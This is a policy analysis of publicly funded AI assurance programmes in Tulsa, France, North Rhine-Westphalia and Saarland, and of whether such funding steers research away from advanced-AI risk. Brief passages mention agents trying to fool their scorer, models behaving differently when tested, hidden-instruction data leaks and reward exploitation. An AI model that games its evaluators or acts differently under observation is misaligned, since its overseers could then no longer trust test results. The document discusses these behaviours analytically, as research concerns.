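The largest promise of jobs comes from Tulsa, Oklahoma. In October 2023 the US Economic Development Administration (EDA), the federal agency for regional growth, named 31 places as "Tech Hubs" and invited them to compete for funding. One was the Tulsa Hub for Equitable & Trustworthy Autonomy (THETA), a consortium of more than 70 members under Tulsa Innovation Labs, a local development organisation. In early 2024 THETA asked for $70.8 million.

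In that application, THETA defined trustworthy and equitable autonomous systems as ones that act "without human intervention while prioritizing safety, security, privacy, and public trust". It gave drones, self-driving vehicles and robots as examples, and said their designers should also consider fairness, transparency and accountability. Trustworthiness in this sense is a property of a particular machine, and a buyer can ask for proof of it. The consortium hoped that such machines worldwide would one day carry the label "Tested and Made in Tulsa, USA".

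Two of its seven projects included testing or certification. One would help certify the cybersecurity of drones under Green UAS, a scheme run by a trade body, the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI). The other was a test site called SAFE-T, where companies, researchers and regulators could try out drones and other autonomous systems. The remaining five covered start-ups, small manufacturers, access to AI for neglected communities, training and management.

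SAFE-T goes somewhat beyond testing single products. THETA complained that existing test sites and rules mostly deal with one operator at a time, while real airspace would contain drones from many operators. Drones that each pass their own test might still cause trouble together. Research on that problem could be useful well outside Tulsa, including to people who study large groups of AI agents. The plan also included red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

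The application gives two reasons for caring about safety. One is national security, because an enemy could hack or misuse drones, and the other is commercial. The consortium mentioned drone crashes in Switzerland and the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona, then cited a poll in which only 48% of Americans thought AI applications safe and secure. It warned that adoption would be slow and investors would stay away if such worries continued to outweigh the perceived benefits. Officials in the Rhineland also treated harm as something that might slow the market. A funder who reasons this way has good grounds to prevent a crash that would make the news, but much weaker grounds to study a danger that customers have not noticed.

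To forecast 60,000 new jobs by 2034, the consortium assumed that each direct job would create five indirect ones, so only about 10,000 of the jobs would be direct. It also forecast $1.6 billion in extra sales, at roughly $130,000 per direct worker, which implies a slightly different figure of about 12,300 direct workers. At 10,000 direct jobs, the requested federal money would come to about $7,100 per job, which seems very little even with the matching money and private investment the consortium expected. The first-round application, THETA's *Tulsa Hub for Equitable Trustworthy Autonomy* (2023), had even mentioned "creating hundreds of thousands of jobs". Applicants competing for development money have good reason to choose generous assumptions.

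The consortium set three main goals for the hub as a whole: jobs, new companies and a larger share of the world market. It set no goal for reducing accidents or successful attacks, although safety was part of its definition. A safety study would therefore add little to the results that the hub's managers report.

### What the money has paid for since 2024

The EDA announced in July 2024 that it would award Tulsa about $51 million, or 72% of the request. According to EDA's *Biden-Harris Administration’s Tech Hubs Program Awards Approximately $51 Million to the Tulsa*, the money was for six projects. The EDA funded the test site but not the seventh proposed project, a studio for founding start-ups that was probably the most commercial part of the plan. The agency gave no reason for leaving out the studio, but a funder that ranks projects purely by their commercial promise seems unlikely to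 have done so.

The test site's own grant has strictly commercial targets. HigherGov's *ED25HDQ0G0032*, a copy of the federal award record, lists the grant as $7.0 million over five years from December 2024, about a seventh of the total. SAFE-T should have its first client early in the second year, earn $500,000 by the end of the third and have five paying clients by the end of the fifth. More than half of the money goes to one contractor, DronePort Network. Unmanned Airspace's *DronePort Network awarded USD 3.6M to develop urban UAS testbed in Tulsa* reports that the company will design the site and oversee the installation of aircraft tracking, weather and cybersecurity equipment.

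The $500,000 target is small compared with the $7 million grant, so client fees will not determine what SAFE-T does in its early years. Their influence should grow after 2029. In its application, THETA expected the site to depend on fees once federal support ended, and a site that depends on fees will test what its clients want to sell. Researchers could still use the equipment to study other questions if somebody paid for their time.

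The University of Tulsa's *UTulsa performing critical reviews of products seeking Green UAS certification* reports five completed reviews and three more under way. For each product, staff check 240 security controls, such as software updates, backups, passwords, firewalls and staff training. They also consider whether someone could hack the controller or interfere with a drone's communications. These checks are sensible, but none of the university's examples is specific to AI, and all of them would apply equally to a drone that follows a fixed route without any learned software.

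The first certificate went to a drone made by Wingtra. The US Defense Department and other federal agencies can buy certified drones, according to Aerospace Innovations' *Tulsa Innovation Labs Takes Flight*. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to pay for certification themselves, and some of this work might have gone ahead without the EDA's money.

The hub also has a looser connection with AI safety through an AI centre in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa. HigherGov's *ED24HDQ0G0417* records a $10.6 million grant for the centre. Its laboratory, a partnership with Microsoft, opened on 21 May 2026, according to Microsoft and Black Tech Street (2026). The Oklahoma Department of Commerce's *Microsoft and Black Tech Street Launch Greenwood Cyber + AI Lab* lists "Responsible AI development" as one of the laboratory's four areas of work, alongside start-ups, critical infrastructure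 security, and autonomous systems.

The grant record instead lists familiarity with AI, readiness for work, new start-ups and regional competitiveness as expected results. The money pays for three full-time laboratory staff, two people for community programmes and three part-timers. Microsoft's engineers also work in the laboratory, and the plan mentions support for federally funded research, so the project may still produce some safety research. But counting all $10.6 million as spending on responsible AI would badly overstate that spending.

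Work Shift, a news site about education and employment, reported in 2025 that most of the expected drone jobs "are not yet here", so a local college designed its courses to suit other industries too, such as food manufacturing. In *Tulsa Recognized as a Leader in American Drone Innovation* (2026), the George Kaiser Family Foundation, one of the hub's main donors, counted more than 200 training certificates and 67 apprenticeships by January 2026. These numbers are small compared with even 10,000 direct jobs, but the forecast runs to 2034, so it is too early to call it a failure. Smith (2026), in *Osage LLC, city leaders celebrate groundbreaking of Skyway Range expansion*, reported that work on a 44,000-square-foot drone factory and command centre began on 3 December 2026 at the range where SAFE-T is based.

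According to NADO's *U.S. Department of Commerce Announces Relaunch of Tech Hubs Program*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cancelled six Tech Hubs awards in May 2025 that the previous administration had announced that January. The cancelled awards were to other hubs, and Tulsa kept its funding. Lutnick said in a Commerce Department statement that the programme would now "prioritize national security", along with project quality, benefit to taxpayers and a fair process.

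Tulsa could not enter the next competition, which EDA's *Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs (Tech Hubs)* limited to the 19 hubs that had not yet won a grant of this kind. In July 2026 the agency chose six of them to receive a total of $169 million. EDA's *U.S. Department of Commerce Intends to Invest $169 Million in Tech Hubs* (2026) lists winners working on medicines, quantum technology, critical minerals, forest products, nuclear energy and biological manufacturing, but none working on trustworthy AI.

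The word "trustworthy" has also gone from the Tulsa hub's name. EDA's *Tulsa Tech Hub* now describes the core technology as "secure autonomous systems" and adds logistics and defence to the uses the agency named in 2024. The AI centre, which in 2024 was to serve "underserved communities", now serves small businesses and community members. The projects are largely the same: drone certification, the test site, help for manufacturers, the AI centre and training. Because funders can relabel programmes in this way, counting safety research by programme title is unreliable. A search for "trustworthy" would have found a $51 million safety hub in Tulsa in 2024 but would miss it now.

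The EDA also probably didn't draw anyone in Tulsa away from research on advanced AI. AUVSI launched Green UAS in August 2022, before the Tech Hubs competition began. In May 2024, two months before the award, AUVSI (2024) announced that the University of Tulsa and Oklahoma State University would join the scheme. Both universities were already applying for the federal money by then, so they may have counted on it, but they had the relevant specialists long before. THETA cited Oklahoma State's 50-year partnership with NASA and the University of Tulsa's record in cybersecurity. The EDA seems to have chosen the region for the engineers already there, most of whom would probably have kept working on aircraft and network security without the grant.

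## Two programmes built to certify industrial AI, in France and North Rhine-Westphalia

Finished programmes are evidence of what funders get, which can differ from what they wanted when they set the grant terms. Confiance.ai, which ran in France from 2021 to 2024, was national industrial policy, with large companies involved at every stage. Certified AI is a regional project in North Rhine-Westphalia, funded by the state's economics ministry. Both set out to help companies show that their AI products work, and both produced most of what they had promised. There is very little evidence that they steered research by drawing in people who would otherwise have studied more advanced systems, although companies clearly influenced what Confiance.ai treated as a safety problem.

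### How French companies chose the problems

In July 2019 eight French industrial companies signed a manifesto pledging to make AI a source of growth and jobs in their sectors. Six of them later helped found Confiance.ai: Airbus, Air Liquide, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo. The other founders were Atos, Naval Group, Sopra Steria and four research organisations: CEA (the parent of CEA-List), the computer science institute Inria, and the technology institutes Saint Exupéry and SystemX. SystemX ran the programme.

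The launch announcement, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), lists a four-year budget of €45 million, including €30 million from the state, and more than 300 full-time equivalent staff at Saclay, near Paris, and in Toulouse. If 300 people had worked for all four years, the budget would have been €37,500 per person per year, which is too little to employ an engineer in France. Either the staff figure is in person-years, or the partners paid for much of the work outside the official budget.

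At the launch, Cédric O, the junior minister for digital affairs, defined trusted AI as "AI for critical systems", meaning systems whose failure could seriously harm people or property. That definition excludes a language model that deceives its users, unless the model is built into a critical system such as an aircraft or a power station. The government thus settled much of the programme's scope before any researcher had written a work plan. The French Ministry of the Economy (2021) also announced that investment in trusted AI would rise from €45 million to €271 million.

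Within that scope, companies supplied the problems that Confiance.ai worked on. Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier (2022), in *The wall of safety for AI*, call it "an industry-oriented project" and list four conditions for a use case. The company needed a product feature that used AI, and an authority had to have questioned whether to accept that feature. The company also had to share its data or knowledge base, and the person responsible for the product had to help evaluate the programme's tools. Valeo supplied a camera system that interprets road scenes, Renault its weld inspection, and Safran another visual inspection task. Airbus supplied two cases, one on aerial photographs and one on avoiding mid-air collisions.

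The condition about doubts probably limited the research most. A danger could become a use case only if it already worried someone with the power to refuse a product, which excluded dangers that might appear only in later, more capable systems. The programme's definition of AI also followed industrial demand. Awadid, Robert and Langlois write in *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems* that they reduced AI to machine learning because that was the technique industry mostly considered using.

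Braunschweig and his co-authors also describe a topic that the programme deliberately left out. They list five "walls" that AI might crash into. The fifth is "inhumanity", by which they mean that machines lack common sense, causal reasoning and slow, deliberate thought. They considered these issues crucial and thought they could completely change the safety of AI, but the fifth wall seemed to need long-term research "and thus is not addressed by the program". The four-year timetable therefore excluded a safety topic. The three were worried about missing abilities, so the topic was not quite advanced-AI risk, where research on loss of control is mostly about abilities that machines may gain.

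The programme planned to take on harder problems each year. Under the schedule Mattioli and Gelin presented in 2021, it would begin with uses where an error does little damage and reach highly critical ones by 2024. Its scale ranks uses by potential harm, so a very capable model that only drafts letters would rank low.

### From intended purpose to monitoring

Engineers who build aircraft or trains usually follow a sequence that textbooks draw as a V. They specify the whole system and then its parts down the left side, then test the parts and finally the whole against those specifications up the right side. Awadid and colleagues wanted to fit machine learning into this sequence. Nobody had yet written a detailed guide for doing so, partly because systems engineers and machine-learning specialists work in separate cultures.

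Renault's weld camera can illustrate the steps, with invented numbers. The engineers first write down its intended purpose, which is to advise an inspector whether a weld is good. They then define the operating conditions, such as lighting, types of weld and sharpness of the photographs. *Empowering the trustworthiness* (2022), a paper from the programme's first phase, says the definition of these conditions usually determines which data the engineers collect.

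The engineers test robustness next. Suppose the camera must be right 99% of the time. They blur the test photographs step by step and find that accuracy stays above 99% up to a blur of 3 pixels but falls to 95% at 5 pixels. They can retrain the model on blurred photographs or restrict its use to blurs of up to 3 pixels. This test covers only the photographs they tried. Formal verification goes further, proving mathematically that no disturbance below a certain size can change the model's output. Because it takes a lot of resources, Awadid and his co-authors recommend it only for models that have already done well in ordinary tests.

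The engineers can explain a verdict by covering one patch of the photograph at a time and recording how much the model's output changes. If covering the weld makes no difference but covering the background does, the model has learned the wrong thing. Braunschweig and colleagues tried about a dozen explanation methods and found that none fully solved the problem. They hoped explanations would help developers find faults, help inspectors on the line, and convince the quality manager to trust the system. The last use is risky if nobody checks that the explanations are accurate.

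Finally, the engineers add a monitor, which could measure the blur in each new photograph, warn the staff at 2.5 pixels and block the model's output above 3. Confiance.ai aimed to develop components that monitor themselves this way, giving an alert near the limits of their operating conditions and stopping beyond them.

Alerts and automatic stops would be useful for AI agents too, but normal operation is much harder to specify for an agent that can write and run its own programs. An agent might also try to fool its monitor, as OpenAI's agents tried to fool their scorer in July 2026.

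### Results at Air Liquide, Renault and Thales

Air Liquide, which sells industrial gases, uses cameras to count bottles in its outdoor stock. It had trained the counting model mostly on sunny daytime images, so the model did worse at night and in rain or snow. The programme's researchers wrote software that removes raindrops and snowflakes from each image and makes night look like day before passing the image to the original model, which they did not retrain. IRT SystemX (2025) reports that this halved the counting error at night and raised precision above 98%, and that Air Liquide has put the software into its production chain.

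Renault engineers had already shown that AI could check the welds on vehicle frames, but quality managers were reluctant to use it, especially on critical welds. CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* (2024) describes the Renault trial as the first end-to-end evaluation of the method, with tools for robustness, explanation and monitoring. It does not report that the quality managers accepted the system. Thales applied the method to a model that finds objects of interest in aerial images. Its engineers checked the algorithm, added synthetic images to the training data and measured performance, which CEA-List calls "initial steps" towards industrial use. Of these three showcase results, only Air Liquide's was clearly in daily use.

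In March 2024 the programme counted 120 published documents and more than 60 software components, 30 of which it had developed itself. Its former president later gave slightly different totals in *Stratégies d’industrialisation de l’IA de confiance pour les applications industrielles critiques* (Mangeant, 2025): more than 130 guides, more than 50 components, 13 industrial use cases and 85 scientific publications. The number of components may have fallen because the partners stopped maintaining some of them.

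Some of this work was at an early stage. One component, TADkit, combines about a dozen methods for spotting anomalies in measurements over time, such as sensor readings from a machine. IRT SystemX puts it at technology readiness level 3 and notes that the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* accepted a paper on it. It would not have qualified for the Rhineland call, which required level 6. An industrial programme can evidently fund early-stage methods, at least when its partners can see a use for them.

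In September 2025 the programme's partners and other organisations founded the European Trustworthy AI Association in Brussels to maintain the method and the tools. Six partners had spent a year preparing the association with support from France 2030. By November, more than 30 organisations from countries including Germany, Norway, Greece and Canada had joined, according to the association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025).

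The association also runs open competitions, in which an industrial sponsor supplies the data and decides what counts as trustworthy. A European carmaker sponsored one on weld inspection, which drew more than a thousand submissions, and the trust score rose from 30 to 85. Competitions like this could influence the research agenda well beyond the researchers a programme funds, because they offer a public ranking and real factory data, which researchers rarely get.

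### What CSIA covers in language models

Confiance.ai did not study generative AI. Its final white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (Morvan, 2024), acknowledges this but adds that some results still apply, including experience with image-generating models and one use case on text. ChatGPT had been available for almost two years by then, but the partners had fixed their roadmap before its release. Any four-year programme might have been as slow to change, whoever funded it.

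In June 2026, SystemX announced a successor, CSIA (*Confiance dans les Systèmes d'IA*, or Trust in AI Systems), which will last 48 months. Its six industrial partners are Octopize, Safenai and four founders of Confiance.ai: Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales. The academic partners are the aerospace laboratory ONERA, Paris-Saclay University and SystemX itself. The partners plan to test their methods on about ten use cases. According to IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026), the industrial partners want generative AI that is "valid, transparent, secure and compliant" with new rules and standards.

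One use case is a chatbot that answers questions about past flights. If a user asks how many flights from Toulouse were diverted last winter, a valid answer matches the records, and a transparent one might show which records the chatbot used. A secure chatbot would not reveal restricted data even if someone had hidden an instruction to do so in a document. Chatbots often fail in these ways, and better methods of preventing this would probably help with more capable models too. CSIA will also add tools for anonymising data, which reduces the risk that a model will reveal personal details.

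The announcement does not mention deception, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. CSIA can reasonably leave out some dangerous capabilities. Whether a model could help someone attack an air traffic network is largely for the company that trained it to determine, and the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test for such dangers. A flight-data chatbot that can only read old records also has few ways to escape human control.

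Deception is harder to set aside because it could undermine the assurance work itself. All the tests rely on a model behaving in use as it did during testing. If a language model detects that it is being tested and answers more carefully as a result, a good score is weak evidence of how it will respond to real users. The partners could study this by asking the flight chatbot the same questions in test-like and ordinary settings and comparing the answers, which would be research on advanced-AI risk with an obvious industrial purpose.

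Another CSIA use case might lead in the same direction without anyone calling it AI safety research. Software that proposes routes for ships is trained through deep reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to maximise a numerical reward. If the reward favours short routes and the simulator understates the danger of shallow water, the software may learn to exploit that error. Researchers who study loss of control worry about the same kind of failure in far more capable systems. CSIA's partners want to build trust in the route software, and finding such failures would be part of that.

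IRT SystemX says it concentrates on applications because the value of AI lies in how acceptable it is and how well companies can integrate it into their systems, not in the models themselves. This view of value is plausible, but it is less useful for judging the risks of general models.

### A quality mark for North Rhine-Westphalia

The German project began with a similar economic aim. In late 2018 the cabinet of North Rhine-Westphalia set up KI.NRW, a body that promotes AI in the state. Fraunhofer IAIS, an applied research institute near Bonn, runs KI.NRW's office. In May 2019 the institute and the Federal Office for Information Security announced that they would write a catalogue for testing AI applications.

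Almost two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, Andreas Pinkwart, the state's economics minister, said that certification would protect the quality mark "KI Made in Germany" by making reliable technology easy to recognise. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog* (2019) also quotes him as saying that it would promote competition between suppliers and help the public accept AI. His reasoning fits the theory that regions fund certification because local firms gain from it, although he also wanted the state's citizens to be able to rely on the AI they use.

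The consortium was broader than a purely commercial project would need. Frauke Rostalski, a law professor in Cologne, led the legal work, and the philosopher Markus Gabriel and his team in Bonn had a central role. According to DIN's *Certified AI*, the funded project started in March 2021 and runs until December 2026, ten months longer than planned. Fraunhofer IAIS coordinates it, and the partners are the universities of Cologne and Bonn, RWTH Aachen and DIN, the German standards body. The information security office is an associated partner, as are about 25 organisations from fields such as telecommunications, finance, chemicals and trade. They discuss the results in "user circles" and test them on use cases. The project also aims to turn its results into commercial services.

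### One application taken through the test catalogue

*Leitfaden zur Gestaltung vertrauenswürdiger Künstlicher Intelligenz*, by Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, divides trustworthiness into six dimensions. Assessors first profile the application, including its purpose and where people will use it. They then decide how much protection it needs in each dimension. The table gives illustrative ratings for Air Liquide's bottle counter, although the counter belonged to the French programme.

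| Dimension | Question about the bottle counter | Need for protection |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Could it put some groups of people at a disadvantage? | Low; it counts objects |
| Autonomy and control | Can a stock clerk correct a wrong count? | Medium |
| Transparency | Can staff find out why a count changed? | Medium |
| Reliability | Is the count right at night and in bad weather? | High, if deliveries depend on it |
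| Safety and security | Could an error injure someone, or an intruder alter the count? | Medium |
| Data protection | Do the cameras film workers? | Medium |

Testing under the catalogue depends on risk, so the assessors would spend little time on fairness and most of their time on reliability. The reliability dimension has five risk areas: ordinary operation, robustness, catching the model's errors, estimating uncertainty, and keeping up with changes over time.

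Under robustness, for example, they would first analyse the risk and set a target, perhaps a counting error below 2% in darkness and rain. Next they would choose criteria for judging success, such as the error on a separate set of night photographs. Then they would document the measures Air Liquide had taken in four groups: data, such as collecting more night photographs; the AI component, which could include cleaning the images; how the model fits into the surrounding system, such as having a clerk check doubtful counts; and operation, such as checking accuracy again each winter.

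The assessors use this evidence to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They repeat the process for the other risk areas, sum up each dimension, and then consider all six together because the dimensions can conflict. For instance, keeping more camera footage might improve the count, but it would also record more of what the workers do.

The project has also developed software for finding weaknesses. Maximilian Poretschkin, who leads the institute's work on AI assurance, explains in Fraunhofer IAIS's *Lösungen für leistungsfähige und vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) that the method begins with an exact description of the inputs a system may receive. For the bottle counter, the engineers might choose five levels of brightness, four of rain and five camera angles, which gives 100 combinations. If the model were 98.3% accurate in 99 of them and 70% accurate in the last,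 its average would still be about 98%, but testing each combination separately would reveal the weak one.

Of the catalogue's dimensions, "autonomy and control" sounds closest to the worry about losing control of AI. Its two risk areas are the division of tasks between people and the application, and whether users have the information and ability to act. For the bottle counter, this means a clerk must be able to notice a wrong number and change it. Researchers on advanced AI use "control" for the harder problem of supervising a system that may work around its supervisors. The catalogue has many pages on control, but neither risk area addresses that problem.

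### Foundation models and Fraunhofer's income

By April 2024 Certified AI had published a white paper on developing trustworthy applications with foundation models, which covered how the particular risks of generative AI affect an application. The project had taken up newer technology but still treated the single application as the thing to test. An assessor might find, for example, that a customer-service chatbot invents discounts. Whether the underlying model could help a criminal break into computers would matter only if that ability put the chatbot or its users at risk.

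A lack of expertise does not explain this choice. Fraunhofer IAIS was also leading OpenGPT-X, a consortium funded by the federal economics ministry that trained large language models in up to 24 European languages for companies to use. The institute therefore had people who knew how such models work inside, and some of them could probably have studied deception if a funder had asked. In this case, economic-development money led researchers to build foundation models as well as certify applications.

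The institute's finances would push it towards such work even without the regional grant. In 2019 contract research accounted for €2.2 billion of the whole Fraunhofer organisation's €2.6 billion research budget. Fraunhofer earned about 70% of that €2.2 billion, or roughly €1.5 billion, from industrial orders and publicly funded projects, according to Fraunhofer IAIS. The federal and state governments provide most of the rest as basic funding.

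"Contract income" therefore includes public grants as well as company money. The grant for Certified AI counts, and so would a grant for research on deceptive models. But Fraunhofer needs outside customers for most of its work, and companies were already asking for assurance. In 2024 Poretschkin said that the institute was getting many enquiries from companies that had built AI prototypes and wanted to use them in mass production. If those companies would have paid for testing methods anyway, the ministry's grant may have changed the research agenda very little. It may mainly have made the results more widely available, since DIN can turn them into shared standards, while a method that one company pays for can stay secret.

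### The case for the programmes

The programmes' leaders and funders judge them by the programmes' own goals. Bruno Bonnell, who was responsible for France 2030, said the state had invested in Confiance.ai to turn excellent AI research into industrial leadership, and called the results significant. Juliette Mattioli of Thales, who chaired its steering committee, said the results were in line with the goals. Both had an interest in the programme's success, but the tools and guides exist, Air Liquide uses one of the tools, and the programme contributed to European standards. The German project produced the catalogue it had announced. It seems unfair to blame either of them for not studying loss of control, which was outside their goals.

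This defence is a fairly good answer to the charge of steering. Thales and Renault engineers had product problems to solve before the state offered any money, and institutes such as SystemX exist to do applied research with industry. About half of the software components in the French catalogue came from outside the programme. The team's weld explanations, for example, used software libraries from two earlier French research efforts, ANITI and DEEL. This suggests that the state selected people who were already working on robustness and explanation, brought them together and paid them to do more of it.

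The programme is more likely to have steered the researchers who joined later. In 2021 it selected 11 laboratories, including groups at Sorbonne Université, Inria and the University of Toulouse, through a call about scientific challenges. By October there were nine doctoral theses and four postdoctoral posts, according to *“Confiance.ai” programme* (2021). A student who wanted to study how neural networks reason might have taken a thesis on robustness because that was the one with a salary. Thirteen posts are few compared with a staff of 300, but young researchers often stay in the field of their thesis, so the effect could last longer than the programme. Detecting it would require knowing what the students had wanted to study and what other offers they had.

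The defence does not address a separate criticism of how governments divide their money. France put €30 million into certifying industrial AI, and the success of that work does not show whether the next €30 million should go to the same purpose. There is a case for doing so, because product failures also injure people, and assurance may have been the better use of French engineers' skills. The criticism applies to the ministers who set the budget rather than the engineers who carried out the programme.

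The programmes' supporters weaken their own defence when they claim a wider purpose. In March 2024 Guillaume Avrin, who coordinated France's national AI strategy, said in a statement published by IRT SystemX that public concern about "highly advanced AI models" underlined the urgency of building trust in AI. He then presented Confiance.ai as a way for industry to develop AI systems securely. Readers could easily have concluded that the programme was studying the most advanced models, when it had left generative AI to its successors.

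## Three institutes and one consortium: founding promises and publication records

Confiance.ai and Certified AI had to deliver specific results by a fixed date, which left their staff little choice of topic. Research institutes usually give people more freedom, so comparing ministers' promises with what researchers then published is a better test of whether funding steers research. Three institutes opened with promises of economic benefit: the DLR Institute for AI Safety and Security in Ulm and Sankt Augustin, CERTAIN in Saarland, and the Responsible AI Research Centre in Adelaide. This section also includes the Walloon consortium ARIAC because its researchers are required to spend only 15% of their time on industrial themes and contact with companies.

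Of the four, only the DLR institute has a full public list of publications. Advanced-AI risk is almost absent from the list, as the hypothesis predicts. But product assurance makes up only about a sixth of it, and much of the rest is physics, quantum computing and data exchange. The institute seems to publish whatever its staff are good at. The evidence from the other three is thinner, and the two best counterexamples probably both began before the grants they acknowledge.

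### A DLR institute for Ulm and Sankt Augustin

DLR's senate decided in December 2020 to set up the institute, which was to combine DLR's existing work on AI security, according to DLR (2020). Anke Kaysser-Pyzalla, chair of DLR's executive board, said that using AI in aviation and transport would largely depend on reliable proof that it was secure enough. Product assurance was therefore part of the plan two years before the state ministers spoke at the opening.

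That opening took place in November 2022. DLR's *Research for reliable and secure artificial intelligence* (2022) gives a planned staff of up to 75 in Ulm, to work on safety in the sense of error-free operation, and 45 in Sankt Augustin, to work on protecting AI from attack and handling sensitive data.

Nicole Hoffmeister-Kraut, the economics minister of Baden-Württemberg, called the institute essential to her state's strategy for bringing AI and quantum computing into industrial use, and said it would support the state's mobility and capital goods sectors. Her counterpart in North Rhine-Westphalia, Mona Neubaur, expected AI to change administration, production and logistics while saving energy, and said that doing this safely was a major concern. Anna Christmann, speaking for the federal economics ministry, said the national economy increasingly depended on AI systems that must work at all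 times. All three spoke of AI as something German organisations would use, and none mentioned that a system might become so capable that it was hard to control.

The institute's largest projects at the time were about sharing data. It coordinated GAIA-X 4 Future Mobility, a group of projects with more than 80 participants, and took part in Catena-X, which sets up data exchange for the car industry. At the opening, staff demonstrated sending an algorithm to a car to process the data it collects while driving, so that the results can be used without sensitive information leaving the vehicle. This is useful engineering, but it has little to do with either kind of AI safety research.

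Neither announcement identifies who pays the institute's core budget. The clearest evidence is that DLR made the institute's creation subject to a decision by the federal parliament, which suggests mostly federal money. The state ministers' speeches at the opening show that both states hoped to benefit, but not that either state paid. DLR's *Institute for AI Safety and Security* gives an economic aim, the "responsible market launch" of ambitious AI products, mainly for road, rail and water transport. Still, if the core budget is ordinary national research funding, the institute is a weaker test of regional industrial policy than the ministers' speeches suggest.

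### Sorting 204 entries by title

On 10 April 2026, DLR's *Einträge mit Themengebiet "Institut für KI-Sicherheit"* contained 204 entries, including journal papers, conference talks, student theses, software releases and a talk to a Lions Club. The table classifies all of them by title alone, because the list has no abstracts.

An entry counts as product assurance if its title is about testing, monitoring, attacking, documenting, certifying or improving the reliability of an AI component or an automated vehicle, or about the quality of an AI system's training data. An entry counts as advanced-AI risk if its title is about the control, alignment, deceptive behaviour or dangerous capabilities of general-purpose AI. Entries that might be product assurance but have unclear titles go into a separate row.

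| Category | Entries | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product assurance | 34 | 17% | An engineering framework for certifying AI in aviation |
| Possibly product assurance | 15 | 7% | Systems engineering for AI-based systems |
| Advanced-AI risk | 1 | 0.5% | Aligning large language models |
| Both | 0 | 0% | None |
| Neither | 154 | 75% | Predicting chaotic systems with four quantum bits |

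The 34 clear cases match the founding promises fairly well. Twelve are about road vehicles and eleven about aviation. One paper counts in both groups because it transfers a monitoring method from aircraft to cars. Eight titles refer to the operational design domain, a system's stated conditions of use. Two entries from 2025 and 2026 set out frameworks for certifying AI in aircraft, which Kaysser-Pyzalla had said the industry would need.

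Counting entries exaggerates the number of separate projects. Three of the 34 describe the same image-scaling attack on software that recognises traffic signs. In this kind of attack, someone alters a large photograph so that it looks normal to a person but turns into a different picture when the software shrinks it for the model. Two more entries describe a single attack on speech recognition for ship radio. DLR lists some of its physics work several times too.

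The only entry on advanced-AI risk is *Aligning Large Language Models During Inference Time*, a master's thesis that Julian Vogt submitted at Ruhr University Bochum in 2024. Inference-time methods change a finished model's answers without retraining it. Researchers use them to make chatbots more polite as well as less dangerous, so counting the thesis as work on advanced-AI risk is generous.

Two of the uncertain titles use similar vocabulary. One is about the limits of "meaningful human control" of AI at sea, and the other is about a language model that helps with "human-AI alignment" in air traffic control. Both seem to be about particular applications, but some readers would put them under advanced-AI risk, which would raise the total from one to three, or 1.5% of the list. Under any reasonable classification, the subject is a tiny part of the institute's work.

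Six titles mention language models, and apart from Vogt's thesis they treat the models mostly as tools. Their topics include adding outside knowledge to a model, training one across several computers without pooling the data, and controlling who may see the information that a model retrieves. The institute thus had people with some relevant skills, but they were using those skills for other purposes.

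The publication record is weak evidence at best that the institute moved toward product assurance as it grew. Clear cases rose from six of the 58 entries dated 2021 to 2023 (10%) to 28 of the 146 dated 2024 or later (19%), as one would expect from steering. But when uncertain titles are included, the shares are 21% and 25%, and the rise almost disappears. Even the larger difference could easily be chance with numbers this small.

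### Physicists in a safety institute

The 154 entries that fit neither category are at least as informative as the 34 that fit the hypothesis. Some match the ministers' promises but are not safety research. Nineteen are about quantum computing, which Hoffmeister-Kraut had named as part of her strategy, or tensor networks, a related mathematical technique. Seven titles in the whole list include the name Gaia-X, the European data initiative behind the mobility projects.

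Other papers are hard to connect with any founding promise. Twenty titles mention reservoir computing, a simple kind of neural network that is good at predicting chaotic systems. Ten are about hyperuniformity, a hidden order in materials that look random. One paper is about how often hot, bright stars have companions, and another is about how bacteria stick to surfaces.

Michael Andreas Klatt, a physicist, is an author of 20 entries, almost a tenth of the list, and none of them meets the rule for product assurance. Oscar Hernan Ramirez Agudelo is an author of the star paper and of several papers on how flawed data affects AI models. He seems to have taken up the institute's subject while finishing older work in astronomy. If so, working there did change one person's topic, but the change was from astronomy to product assurance and took nothing away from research on advanced-AI risk.

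This pattern fits the theory that a region mainly wants jobs and investment, since research topics would then depend on who is hired. DLR advertises for physicists, mathematicians, engineers and natural scientists as well as computer scientists, and the physicists it hires will publish physics. A minister who wanted certified products for local carmakers might have questioned the number of talks about crystals, but one who wanted research posts in Ulm would have had no reason to object.

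DLR itself may have wanted some of this physics. Klatt gave the introduction at a DLR workshop on the DataMat project, so part of his work may belong to an official programme. He would then have had less freedom in choosing that work, but the programme would still have had nothing to do with certifying AI.

The institute evidently had room for research outside product assurance, but almost nobody there studied advanced AI. The simplest explanation is that it employed few people who wanted to. The founding aims could have contributed to this if specialists in deceptive models read about road, rail and water transport and applied elsewhere. But the aims would then have affected recruitment, which is closer to selecting researchers than to steering their work.

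### Quality seals in Saarland

CERTAIN, the Centre for European Research in Trusted AI, has the clearest link to regional policy of the three institutes. It is legally part of DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and started in Saarbrücken in September 2023. Saarland University's *CERTAIN* (2023) reports that the European Regional Development Fund (ERDF) funds the centre through the toCERTAIN project, but does not give the amount. Saarland's innovation minister, Jürgen Barke, said that almost every part of the economy would need AI, and hoped the state would become Europe's focal point for research on trusted AI. The plans also included help for start-ups.

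CERTAIN's main aim is to develop technologies that guarantee an AI system performs exactly as designed. The founders stressed the need for certificates or quality seals. Philipp Slusallek, the founding director, argued that guarantees have to come first because people can't meaningfully discuss a system's ethics without them.

This kind of guarantee requires a specification to check the system against, and nobody wrote one for most of what a large language model can do. One can still guarantee narrow properties, such as never printing a customer's account number. But a model could have all these properties and still be dangerous in ways nobody had thought to rule out.

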